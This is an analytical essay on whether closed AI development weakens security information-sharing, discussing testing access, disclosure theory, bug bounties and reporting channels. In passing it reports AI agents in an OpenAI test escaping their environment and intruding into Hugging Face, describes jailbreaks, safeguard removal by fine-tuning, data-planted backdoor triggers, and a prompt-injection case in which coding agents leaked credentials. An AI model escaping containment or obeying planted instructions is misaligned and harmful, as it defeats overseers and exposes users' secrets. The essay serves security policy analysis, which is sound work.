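# Closed AI development, security information-sharing and interoperable security frameworks

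## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

In closed development, a company builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model and keeps its weights, training data and code inside the company. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. Outsiders can use a closed, or proprietary, model only through a product such as a chatbot or through an API, an interface that lets other software send the model requests and receive its answers. Anthropic sells closed models, Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed ones, and the three compete. Each learns things about security that the others would find useful, such as which prompts defeat a safeguard, how an attacker tried to copy a model, or what went wrong during a test. Critics of closed development argue that it keeps this knowledge from spreading and so weakens AI security in general.

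Haiman Wong (2025) makes this claim in one sentence of *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, Policy Study 319 of the R Street Institute, a US free-market think tank. She writes that closed development is siloed by nature, which "may limit or even disincentivize opportunities for collaboration and information-sharing" and so impede interoperable and resilient security frameworks for AI. An interoperable security framework is a set of terms, data formats, controls or protocols that lets people describe, check and defend different developers' systems in the same way.

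If the silo is inherent, it comes from closed development itself rather than the habits of today's companies, and regular sharing among closed developers would count against the claim. But Wong commits herself to very little by writing "may". "Limit" suggests that a company is unable to share what it knows, while "disincentivize" suggests that it could share but sees no profit in doing so.

The sentence closes a passage in which Wong calls closed AI a "paradox" for cybersecurity. She argues that restricted access reduces tampering and unauthorised use but also creates blind spots, because fewer people work with the system and vulnerabilities specific to it can go unnoticed for longer. She also credits closed models with close oversight, quality control that matters in healthcare, finance and national security, and a way to recoup research costs. She cites a finding from late 2024 that the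 best open models trailed the closed ones by 5 to 22 months; *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes mixed signals about that gap since then. Her recommendations all concern open models, and include deployment guidelines, validation partnerships and liability shields for developers. She doesn't recommend that closed developers share any information with each other, which is odd if not sharing it is a security problem.

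### The source behind the claim

Wong's footnote cites *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024), by Bateman, Baer and colleagues, an essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. The essay came out of a meeting in Italy, and its eighteen authors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. It lists seven points of emerging consensus and seventeen open questions.

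Bateman and colleagues do support part of Wong's argument. They write that releasing a model's weights can improve safety by letting independent researchers find design flaws and help fix them, but that it can also erode safety, because bad actors can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). They also note that frequent, opaque version changes make evaluations hard to reproduce. Someone who documents a flaw one month may be testing a different model the next.

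The essay does not support Wong's main point, because it doesn't discuss developers withholding security information from one another or interoperable security frameworks. It does mention silos in a passage on government testing, which says that national security evaluations may have to stay classified and that this could create silos of information. The essay suggests declassification and security clearances for outside experts as remedies. The citation fits Wong's preceding sentence, about vulnerabilities that stay hidden for longer, far better than it fits her sentence about sharing.

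A companion sentence in the study, on silos and cross-industry standardisation, relies on *Transparency and accountability in AI systems* (2024), a literature review by the legal scholar Ben Chester Cheong. The review describes how auditors of proprietary systems cannot get the data for a thorough check because companies assert trade secrets. This is a real drawback of closed development, but it concerns auditors rather than rival developers.

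The claim was therefore published without evidence for its central step. It may still be true, and some powerful companies support versions of it. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promotes open tools for AI security. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes an Nvidia vice-president as saying that open development "produces stronger defense". SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports the company's complaint that too much of the infrastructure for AI security is closed and opaque. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since it sells chips to people who run open models as well as to closed developers. Its complaint also differs from Wong's because it concerns the tools that defenders use, and a closed developer could publish many of those without disclosing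 its incidents.

The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* later went further than Wong, arguing that open scrutiny reliably produces more resilient software than any single institution can produce in private. It cites Linux, Apache and OpenSSL as proof. A competent reader can follow the source code of these programs line by line. Bateman and colleagues point out that nobody can yet analyse an AI model as thoroughly as ordinary code, even with its weights and full documentation. It is therefore uncertain how much of the open-source record carries over to AI.

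### From closed to fully open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. At the closed end, a customer sends text to an API and gets text back. Some developers also give chosen outsiders, such as safety researchers, more access than customers get, which policy writers call structured access. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Many open-weight models have licences with conditions; Meta's licence for Llama, for instance, prohibits uses that would harm people. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, under terms that let others use, change and redistribute them.

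Even careful work can confuse these terms. Wong classifies the paid tiers of ChatGPT as "tiered open-source AI access", but nobody outside OpenAI can download the models behind them, so ChatGPT is clearly closed development under the definitions used here. Bateman and colleagues similarly warn that many open-weight models do not meet the strict definitions of "open-source software".

Keeping a model secret is also different from keeping secret what its developer knows about security. A company can publish its weights without disclosing a break-in at its offices, or guard its weights closely while publishing a detailed account of how criminals misused its chatbot. Wong claims that the secrecy of models leads to secrecy about security, so testing the claim requires evidence that one causes the other.

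### Three links and a rival explanation

The argument has three links, and each can hold or fail without the others.

1. Discovery: closedness makes flaws harder for outsiders to find.
2. Sharing: closedness keeps known flaws from reaching other developers.
3. Frameworks: the missing information makes common security frameworks worse, or prevents them from coming about at all.

Evidence on discovery must compare what researchers can find when they have a model's weights with what they can find through an API. Bateman and colleagues offer some support in principle for this link, but concede that much of the data on the special benefits of open release is anecdotal.

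The way to test the sharing link is to follow real reports and incidents and see who learned of them. Closed development has an advantage here that Wong does not discuss, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, while a developer that has released its weights largely cannot. Bateman and colleagues treat this monitoring after release as a key potential strength of closed models, but note that the public knows little about how often companies do it or how well it works. A closed developer may therefore have information about attacks that an open-weight developer never had, though it may not share it.

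The link to frameworks is the hardest to test, because common standards can fail for reasons unrelated to missing facts. Bateman and colleagues observe that experts have proposed several credible taxonomies of AI's benefits and harms without reaching broad agreement, which they attribute partly to differences in values and interests. More disclosure would not settle that kind of dispute.

Closed development may also have little effect. Competition, law and the novelty of the field could keep developers from sharing security information and leave their standards inconsistent, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

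Competition is the most obvious of these. A company that admits to a flaw gives its rivals a sales argument and perhaps useful technical information, whether or not its weights are open. Competition is also a reason to keep weights closed. If it causes both closed weights and reluctance to share security information, the two will appear together even if neither causes the other. One way to separate these explanations is to compare products within a single company. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its Gemini models closed, with the same lawyers and competitors for both. If Google is equally reluctant to disclose incidents in both product lines, closed weights are a poor explanation for that reluctance.

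The usual legal worry is that antitrust rules, which forbid competitors to collude, or the threat of lawsuits will deter companies from talking to each other. The Internet Governance Project (2026) disagrees about antitrust and calls the legal obstacles a myth, because US agencies have maintained for more than two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information does not violate antitrust law. It blames poor information-sharing on government-managed clearinghouses that fail to deliver anything timely or useful. If that is right, neither publishing weights nor changing the law would help.

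The field's novelty may matter most for standards. Fortune (2026) describes overlapping frameworks, competing recommendations, and practitioners who have not yet agreed on what it would mean to measure whether an AI system is secure. This is a surplus of frameworks, whereas Wong's sentence suggests a shortage. A young discipline would probably have such a surplus under any policy on weights. Closed development may still contribute to the disagreement, because practitioners might agree sooner if they had seen more of what the big developers have seen.

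### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

Here, a flaw is any property of an AI system that can lead to a security or safety failure. Some flaws are behaviours that no single patch removes. For example, a jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, and if a developer blocks one wording, another may still work. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit to break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

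AI products also contain ordinary software, which has its own vulnerabilities. Wong's two main examples of risk in open-source AI are of this kind. In the first, attackers used a vulnerability in Ray, an open-source framework for running large AI workloads, to steal credentials and take control of servers. In the second, the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database of chat histories and access keys exposed, a mistake it could have made just as easily with a closed model.

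Vulnerabilities that AI systems find in other people's software are a further category, which has grown very large since 2026. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding such vulnerabilities. In May 2026 it told these partners that they could share their findings outside the programme. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* describes the change as permission to publish flaws "spotted in the AI model", but the model had spotted the flaws in operating systems, browsers and other programs. The error matters because a company's willingness to report thousands of bugs in other people's code does not show whether it would tell a competitor how to jailbreak its own model.

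In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reports that there had been so many critical disclosures by late October 2026 that the phrase "Black October" was circulating. He connects this surge with the cyber capabilities of AI models.

### Reporting, sharing and responding

Software security has an established vocabulary for what happens after someone finds a flaw, and most proposals for AI borrow it.

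Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately, giving the vendor time to fix it, and then publishing it. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects are an example, and they show that fixes can fall behind reports. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* counted 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported across 281 projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of them. Researchers who probe a closed model often want a safe harbour before they report anything. A safe harbour is a promise, by contract or by law, that nobody will punish them for conduct within set limits.

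CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each known software vulnerability a unique identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The vulnerability in Ray is CVE-2023-48022. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), the list held about 327,000 records in April 2026, and 502 organisations had the authority to assign identifiers. The head of vulnerability response at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that AI companies should be better represented in the programme.

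Information sharing is wider and less formal. Organisations voluntarily and continually tell one another about threats, flaws and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, several developers might each notice part of a campaign of adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on another company's outputs, at scale and against that company's terms, to copy its model's abilities. By comparing suspicious accounts, the developers could see the whole campaign. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a permanent organisation through which firms in one sector exchange such information. A bank that spots a new fraud scheme can warn the rest through the banking ISAC. Among AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does some of the same work.

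Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority, usually under a legal duty, that a defined event has happened. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require frontier AI developers to report what the laws call critical safety incidents. Incident response is the work of detecting an incident, containing it, finding the cause and repairing the damage.

One case illustrates the difference between incident response, voluntary disclosure and incident reporting. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, several agents (AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code) escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's detection of the intrusion was incident response. OpenAI's public summary on 21 July was voluntary disclosure. A filing with a state authority would have been incident reporting, but Arnold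 and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three state laws arguably did not require one.

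## How flaws are found in closed and open models

A customer who asks a closed chatbot a question sees only the answer, not the steps that produce it. The developer's software usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model. One filter may check the question before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the customer. Inside the model, the text becomes long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through the network's layers until the last layer produces words.

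Even a simple result from a closed chatbot can be hard to interpret for someone looking for flaws. Suppose the chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may have learned in training to refuse such requests, the system prompt may forbid the topic, or a filter may have caught the word "poison". The refusal looks the same in every case, but if only the filter blocked the request, rephrasing it might get the recipe.

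Unannounced changes make tests hard to repeat from month to month, and they can also spoil a test in progress. A model's answers vary between runs, so a tester has to try an attack many times to learn how often it succeeds. If the developer adjusts a filter halfway through, the measured success rate describes neither the old system nor the new one. When an attack stops working, the tester can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or only blocked one wording.

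### What a tester can do with each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as an auditor being able only to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one of its weights or inputs changed slightly. With gradients, an attacker can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, whereas someone using an API has to guess and try again. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, data, documentation and internal test results.

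| Access | What a tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Send prompts, read answers, count how often an attack works | Activations, system prompt, filters, training data, unannounced changes |
| Downloadable weights | Also compute gradients, read activations, fine-tune the model, keep a fixed copy | Training data and often code, the developer's own test results, any filters around a hosted version |
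| Weights, data and code | Also search the data for errors or planted text, and retrain the model with changes | Internal tests and records of misuse, unless the developer publishes them too |

The ability to fine-tune a model is perhaps the biggest advantage testers get from having its weights. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still contain the knowledge to answer them, and a tester can find out by training the refusals away and asking again. Downloaded weights also don't change, so another laboratory can repeat the test on the same model years later.

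Weights reveal much less than training data about where a flaw came from. If somebody planted examples in the training data so that a particular phrase switches off the model's safeguards, a tester who has the data can search it for suspicious text. A tester with only the weights would have to find the phrase by chance or detect traces of it among billions of numbers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even white-box access, which it takes to include the source code and training procedure, typically leaves out the training data. Many open-weight releases omit the code as well.

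API testing has the advantage of examining the product people actually use. An attack on a downloaded model may not work on a hosted version with filters around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box results are faithful to how a system would behave in practice, and that AI suits such audits because testers can easily query it repeatedly. However, the results hold only until the next unannounced update. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have.

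A closed developer can narrow the gap through structured access, which lets selected auditors work with the weights under supervision. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues consider how to arrange this with minimal security risk. How much outsiders can find in a closed model therefore depends partly on company policy, so Wong's word "inherently" is too strong. Supervised access is still a poor replacement for the many people who can examine an open-weight model, because the developer chooses the auditors.

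### A cipher that the enemy can capture

The idea that a system should stay secure even when its design is exposed is much older than software. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher system in *La cryptographie militaire*. The most famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, code books and machines. The key still had to be secret, and the correspondents had to be able to memorise it and change it at will.

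Kerckhoffs's reason was that if many officers carry the equipment, any battle may put it in the enemy's hands. He was less strict about a few people exchanging letters for a short time, and thought many ingenious schemes would do for them. He also had a low opinion of the ciphers then in use. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the official responsible for ciphers was away. The minister asked another officer to try it without the key, and the officer deciphered it within hours. Kerckhoffs felt he had to explain that exposing such weaknesses in print did not make him a bad citizen.

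Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designers of a military cipher should assume that the enemy already has it, though the army need not publish it. The same assumption makes sense for AI system prompts and filters. Many people probe them and their contents are likely to leak, so a filter that works only while attackers don't know its rules is weak.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a much worse argument for publishing weights. A captured cipher machine can't decrypt messages without the key, but a language model has no separate key. Anyone with the weights can run the model and train away its safeguards. A closed developer's weights are rather like a key, since losing them ends the protection, but they are a bad key by Kerckhoffs's standards because the developer can't replace them at will. Theft would also be especially unfavourable because the thieves could use white-box methods while independent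 researchers still had only the API.

### Anderson's theorem

Publication can help outsiders find flaws, but some of those outsiders are attackers. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson describes his 2002 proof that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. He based it on reliability growth models, which predict how often software fails after a given amount of testing.

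Let E_i be the rate at which tests trigger bug i. The probability that this bug is still undetected after t tests is e^(−E_i t), so testers find the easy bugs early and the obscure ones remain. The chance that the next test causes a failure is the sum of the rates of the surviving bugs. In a large system this sum is roughly K/t over a wide range of t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the software about ten times as reliable.

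Suppose that closing the system makes every bug λ times harder to find, so each rate falls from E_i to E_i/λ. If λ is five, a bug that took ten minutes to find now takes 50 minutes, for the vendor's testers and for criminals alike. This slowdown helps the defenders because an attacker needs λ times as long to find a given bug. But it also means that the testers' t tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests on an open system, so they left more bugs behind. The failure rate is therefore (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is K/t again.

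Anderson argues that closing the source code hinders attackers and defenders equally, even though a vendor's own staff can see the code. He notes that a large product may have dozens of paid testers at first and then tens of thousands of outside ones, whose combined effort soon outweighs that of the staff even if flaws are 100 times harder to find without the source (λ = 100).

The theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, that testers find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson didn't think real systems met these conditions, and he spends most of the paper on the exceptions. According to a 1984 study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Bugs can also be related to one another. Banks had protected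 cash-machine PINs with obscure processors for about twenty years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more attacks soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

The assumption that testing is random is also weak, because hostile testers are better at finding flaws than evaluators whom the vendor pays. Anderson also gives an example in which the number of bugs favours the attacker. A system has a million bugs, each of which would show up once in a billion hours of use. An attacker needs only one of them, and will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, so the chance that the defender has removed the one the attacker uses is only about one in a thousand.

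The theorem applies to the ordinary software around a model about as well as it ever did. For the model itself, the assumption that flaws are fixed quickly seems very unlikely to hold, since a developer may block one jailbreak without removing the behaviour behind it. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because developers train models on similar text with similar methods. A prompt that defeats one model is therefore a sensible first thing to try on another, and a flaw found in an open-weight model may help people attack a closed one.

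A closed developer can also monitor use, which creates an asymmetry that was absent from the software Anderson considered. When an attacker tries a thousand prompts through an API, the developer can record all of them, including those that worked. Attackers thus do some of the developer's testing, with the hostility that Anderson valued. How much the developer gains depends on whether it reads its records, and the attacker still gets the first use of any prompt that works.

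Anderson wanted evidence on which of these effects matter most, and suggested studying code that had split into an open and a closed version. The best equivalent for AI would be to offer the same model as a download and through an API, give equally skilled testers equal time with each, and record how quickly they found the same kinds of flaw. Raw counts of published flaws wouldn't show which effects matter most, because differences in users, testers or the quality of the original code can easily hide the effect of openness. Anderson observed, for example, that Windows and Linux each had around fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users.

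### When disclosure helps defenders

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain why computer scientists distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He imagines a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch anyone who saw him fall or read about the pit online. Secrecy works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and can't tell each other what they learned.

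Popular software meets none of these conditions. A hacker can buy many copies, lose several to hidden traps and then publish whatever works, much as players post secrets and cheats soon after a video game comes out. Swire adds that a vendor can't tell millions of users how to fix a flaw without attackers hearing about it too.

Swire developed the idea into a fuller model in 2004. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, the decision to disclose depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source advocates assume that it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, which makes publication the right choice. In the typical military case the reverse is true, so secrecy is right. Swire uses "information sharing" for the case where both effects are large, with the FBI and CIA as an example, and "public domain" for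 the case where both are small. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many third-party users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order users to install a fix.

A closed model falls somewhere between the pit and the popular program. People can probe it easily and exchange jailbreaks online. However, Swire pointed out in an online debate, quoted in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), that attackers can't always try repeatedly, for instance when the software runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access. Developers of closed models can cut off a user's access by banning their account, provided that the user can't easily open another. Nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded the weights.

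Swire also distinguishes the pit, which is discovered once someone falls in, from a hidden camera, which records people without their noticing. A filter that blocks a prompt is like the pit, because the attacker notices the refusal and can adjust. Quiet monitoring for suspicious accounts is closer to the camera. Under his model, developers therefore have better reason to hide how they detect misuse than what their filters block.

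The value of disclosing a flaw also depends on who has to act on it. Once a closed developer knows of a flaw in its service, it can repair it, and a public announcement does little extra for its customers. With an open-weight model, everyone who runs a copy needs to hear about the flaw. But other developers may have the same flaw in their own models, and they are third parties in Swire's sense whether their models are open or closed. A closed developer that fixes its own service without disclosing the flaw can therefore leave its competitors' customers exposed.

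Research on ordinary software offers some evidence of how publishing a flaw affects attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on vulnerabilities after full and limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. An LSE blog post on a comparison of this kind reports that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks both started and ended sooner under full disclosure. It suggests that publicity made defenders deploy countermeasures faster. The result probably carries over to patchable flaws in AI software. For a jailbreak with no reliable remedy, publication might make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner.

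### The security case for closed models

The best argument for closed development is that the developer keeps control after release. It can monitor use, repair the one service everybody uses, and cut off customers who break the rules. If a model turns out to be far more dangerous than its tests suggested, the developer can withdraw it.

Once a model's weights are public, a developer that discovers a flaw can publish a better version, but it can't make anybody delete the old one. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models as having no undo button, because people can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. Bad actors can damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Well-meaning users who fine-tune it for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training by accident, and standard tests often miss the change.

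Licences offer limited protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* cites reports that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that developers have difficulty monitoring open-weight models after release. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. This is reasonable, but it requires open-weight developers to get more right before release.

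One paper reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of July 2025, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The argument for closed models doesn't depend on such misuse, because a developer that can correct mistakes has an advantage over one that can't, even if both make the same mistakes.

A closed developer's control over its model doesn't guarantee that it will repair the flaws its monitoring finds, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does. Silent updates protect every customer overnight, but they also stop researchers from repeating their tests on the earlier version. A developer could keep most of the benefit of these updates while allowing such tests if it announced changes and gave researchers supervised access to older versions.

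### Open code without a prompt fix

Attacks on Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads, suggest that having many readers does not always make code safe quickly. In a campaign known as ShadowRay, attackers exploited the flaw CVE-2023-48022, and thousands of companies were still exposed to it in March 2024. Wong names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users and says attackers could corrupt AI models through the flaw.

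Anyone could read Ray's code. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability because it expected users to run Ray only inside a protected network, but many evidently didn't. The flaw was known and had an identifier, but the developer and the users each had reason to think that securing the system was someone else's job.

ShadowRay supports the conclusion that openness helps people find a flaw but doesn't oblige anyone to deal with it. This is narrower than Wong's reading, which is that unrestricted access made things worse. Anderson's assumption about immediate fixes fails here too. If one company had hosted Ray for everybody, it could have fixed the flaw in one place, but only if it agreed that the flaw existed. The case also shows that the label "closed" can mislead, since a company that guards its weights may still use open-source software and inherit its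 flaws.

### Permission to look

Anderson notes that laws against reporting defects can keep a system closed, much as hardware that nobody can take apart does. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting cash-machine flaws that he and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses. They published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

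Researchers who test closed AI models are usually restricted by contract rather than by court order. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which testers have to do. The developer can respond by closing the researcher's account. Researchers who depend on the model for other work would lose access for that too, and may decide that a risky test isn't worth it. With an open-weight model there is no account to lose, although the licence may still impose conditions.

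In 2024, Longpre and co-authors proposed that the major AI developers offer a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith safety testing, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour is harder to run because a researcher's prompts can look just like a criminal's. Longpre and co-authors suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who counts as a researcher, so that companies would not choose who evaluates them.

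A safe harbour of this kind would remove much of the fear, but researchers would still have no access to gradients or training data, and the model might still change overnight. The safe harbour would help most with flaws that a persistent person can find through an API, such as jailbreaks.

### Measuring how closed developers are

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores major AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose to the public. The average score rose from 37 in 2023, when the index began, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Comparisons between years need some care, because an average can also change when the companies or questions in an index change.

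Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. The index's explanation is that they all have an incentive to avoid a low score but little to gain from a very high one. If so, each will disclose about as much as its peers do, and none has much reason to be the first to disclose more.

Meta's score is the most relevant to Wong's claim. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models but scored in the same part of the table as Anthropic, which sells only closed models, so publishing weights evidently doesn't make a company open about everything else. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index did considerably better, so the scores also reflect effort. They are therefore a rough measure of how much a company tells the public, and a poor guide to how easily a tester could find a flaw in its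 models.

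## How a report of an AI flaw reaches other developers, and where it stops

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it through an established process. Suppose she discovers that a specially made picture lets an attacker run code through a library that decodes images. Browsers, phones and messaging apps use the library, so the flaw also affects products from dozens of companies she has never dealt with.

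She first reports it privately to the library's maintainers, with enough detail for them to reproduce it. They triage the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Then they write a fix during an embargo, a period when everyone involved keeps the flaw secret. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list an embargo, an agreed publication date and a public advisory as common elements of a disclosure policy, but do not require any particular policy.

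The flaw also needs a CVE identifier, which comes from a CVE numbering authority (CNA). Each CNA has permission to assign identifiers for a defined range of products or research, and is often the supplier of the products. Within 72 hours of making an identifier public, the CNA must publish a record naming at least one affected product and the type of flaw.

Other vendors then check whether their products have the flaw. The same identifier applies to all products that share the vulnerable code, so a phone maker can look for the affected library in its own software, and scanning tools can flag computers that still run the old version. The maintainers can therefore warn companies they don't know about.

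The CVE Program's (2026) notes on a July 2026 forum describe complaints about duplicate reports, false positives and unsustainable workloads as AI tools found more and more bugs. Repairs are also slow. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, up from 6% in the June count.

Anthropic adds that some maintainers shipped a fix without publishing an advisory, so silent fixes happen in open-source development too. But anyone can see what changed in open-source code by comparing the old and new versions, while outsiders have no versions to compare when a company adjusts a filter on a hosted chatbot.

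### Finding someone to tell

Suppose the researcher finds a jailbreak that works on chatbots from several developers. Her first difficulty is deciding where to send it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited a given flaw. On several occasions, researchers had asked the team where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer, and the answer was often several places, each with a different form.

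The table gives their findings for three AI developers and for the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates disclosure when a flaw affects several vendors. "No" means they recorded no such provision. They did not survey Microsoft.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Sharing or coordination with other organisations | Required fields |
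|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Google, AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | Yes | 8–9 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI, Report Content form | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | No | No | 6–9 |
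| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |

A jailbreak doesn't fit well into these categories. A security team may not consider it a vulnerability because it may not give an attacker access to anyone's data, and if nobody has misused it yet, there has been no incident. Google divides prompt attacks into four types, accepts reports of three in its reward programme and sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere.

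Short forms make reporting easier but can leave out details the developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, also often exclude model behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that could expose vulnerabilities in critical, high-risk areas. Google's abuse programme covered prompt attacks and training-data extraction but excluded jailbreaks, while Meta's programmes covered only privacy and security issues. DeepSeek, which publishes its models'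 weights, had no bounty for model vulnerabilities. A company that sells only closed models therefore offered a bounty for jailbreaks, while two developers of open-weight models did not.

These terms can change quickly. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes one week in 2026 when Microsoft paid a record $20 million in bounties, Apple capped how many bugs a researcher could file and Google repriced its rewards. All three were reacting to the number of software bugs AI had found.

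The terms attached to a report can also keep it from going further. Reporting channels differ in what they allow people to share with the public or other organisations, and if a confidentiality clause binds the researcher, only the company can warn anyone else. The CVE Program limits this problem for vulnerability identifiers by requiring each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to offer a way to request one without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing its record. A CNA that fails to do this loses its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier, and the researcher can go to another CNA. This helps her get an identifier, but it does not release her from a contract she has already accepted.

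Three of the four company channels in the table provide for sharing or coordination with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. This finding supports the sharing link in Wong's argument more directly than anything she cites. It is still weak evidence, because a study of forms and policies could easily miss a private call between two security teams. Longpre and colleagues blame competitive incentives but do not test that explanation. They also built a new reporting system, so they had some reason to emphasise the failings of the existing ones.

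### Three bounties and no advisory

A report of an AI flaw can reach the right companies without reaching their users, as happened in a case from 2025 and 2026. Security researcher Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University found that AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub could leak passwords and access keys. The agents, which help programmers with code stored on GitHub, were vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads.

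According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic asked whether the flaw could expose more sensitive credentials, and confirmed that it could. In November it paid him $100, slightly raised the flaw's severity rating, which was already critical, and updated the security advice in its documentation. GitHub at first dismissed his report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid him $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

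In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, published in The Register on 15 April 2026, Lyons reported that none of the vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. Guan told her he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version.

Those users had a practical reason to stay on their version. Programmers often pin a tool to one version so that an update does not unexpectedly break their work, and they keep it until they learn of a reason to change. A vulnerability scanner could not alert them because the flaw had no identifier, and Anthropic's new advice could help only people who happened to reread the documentation. The usual defence of closed services, that the company can repair one system for everybody, therefore did not apply to these users.

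Guan's team had to take the finding to all three companies. The Next Web does not mention any of them warning another, although about five months passed between Anthropic receiving its report and GitHub paying for the one it received. A warning from Anthropic might not have achieved much, since GitHub was initially unconvinced by a report about its own product.

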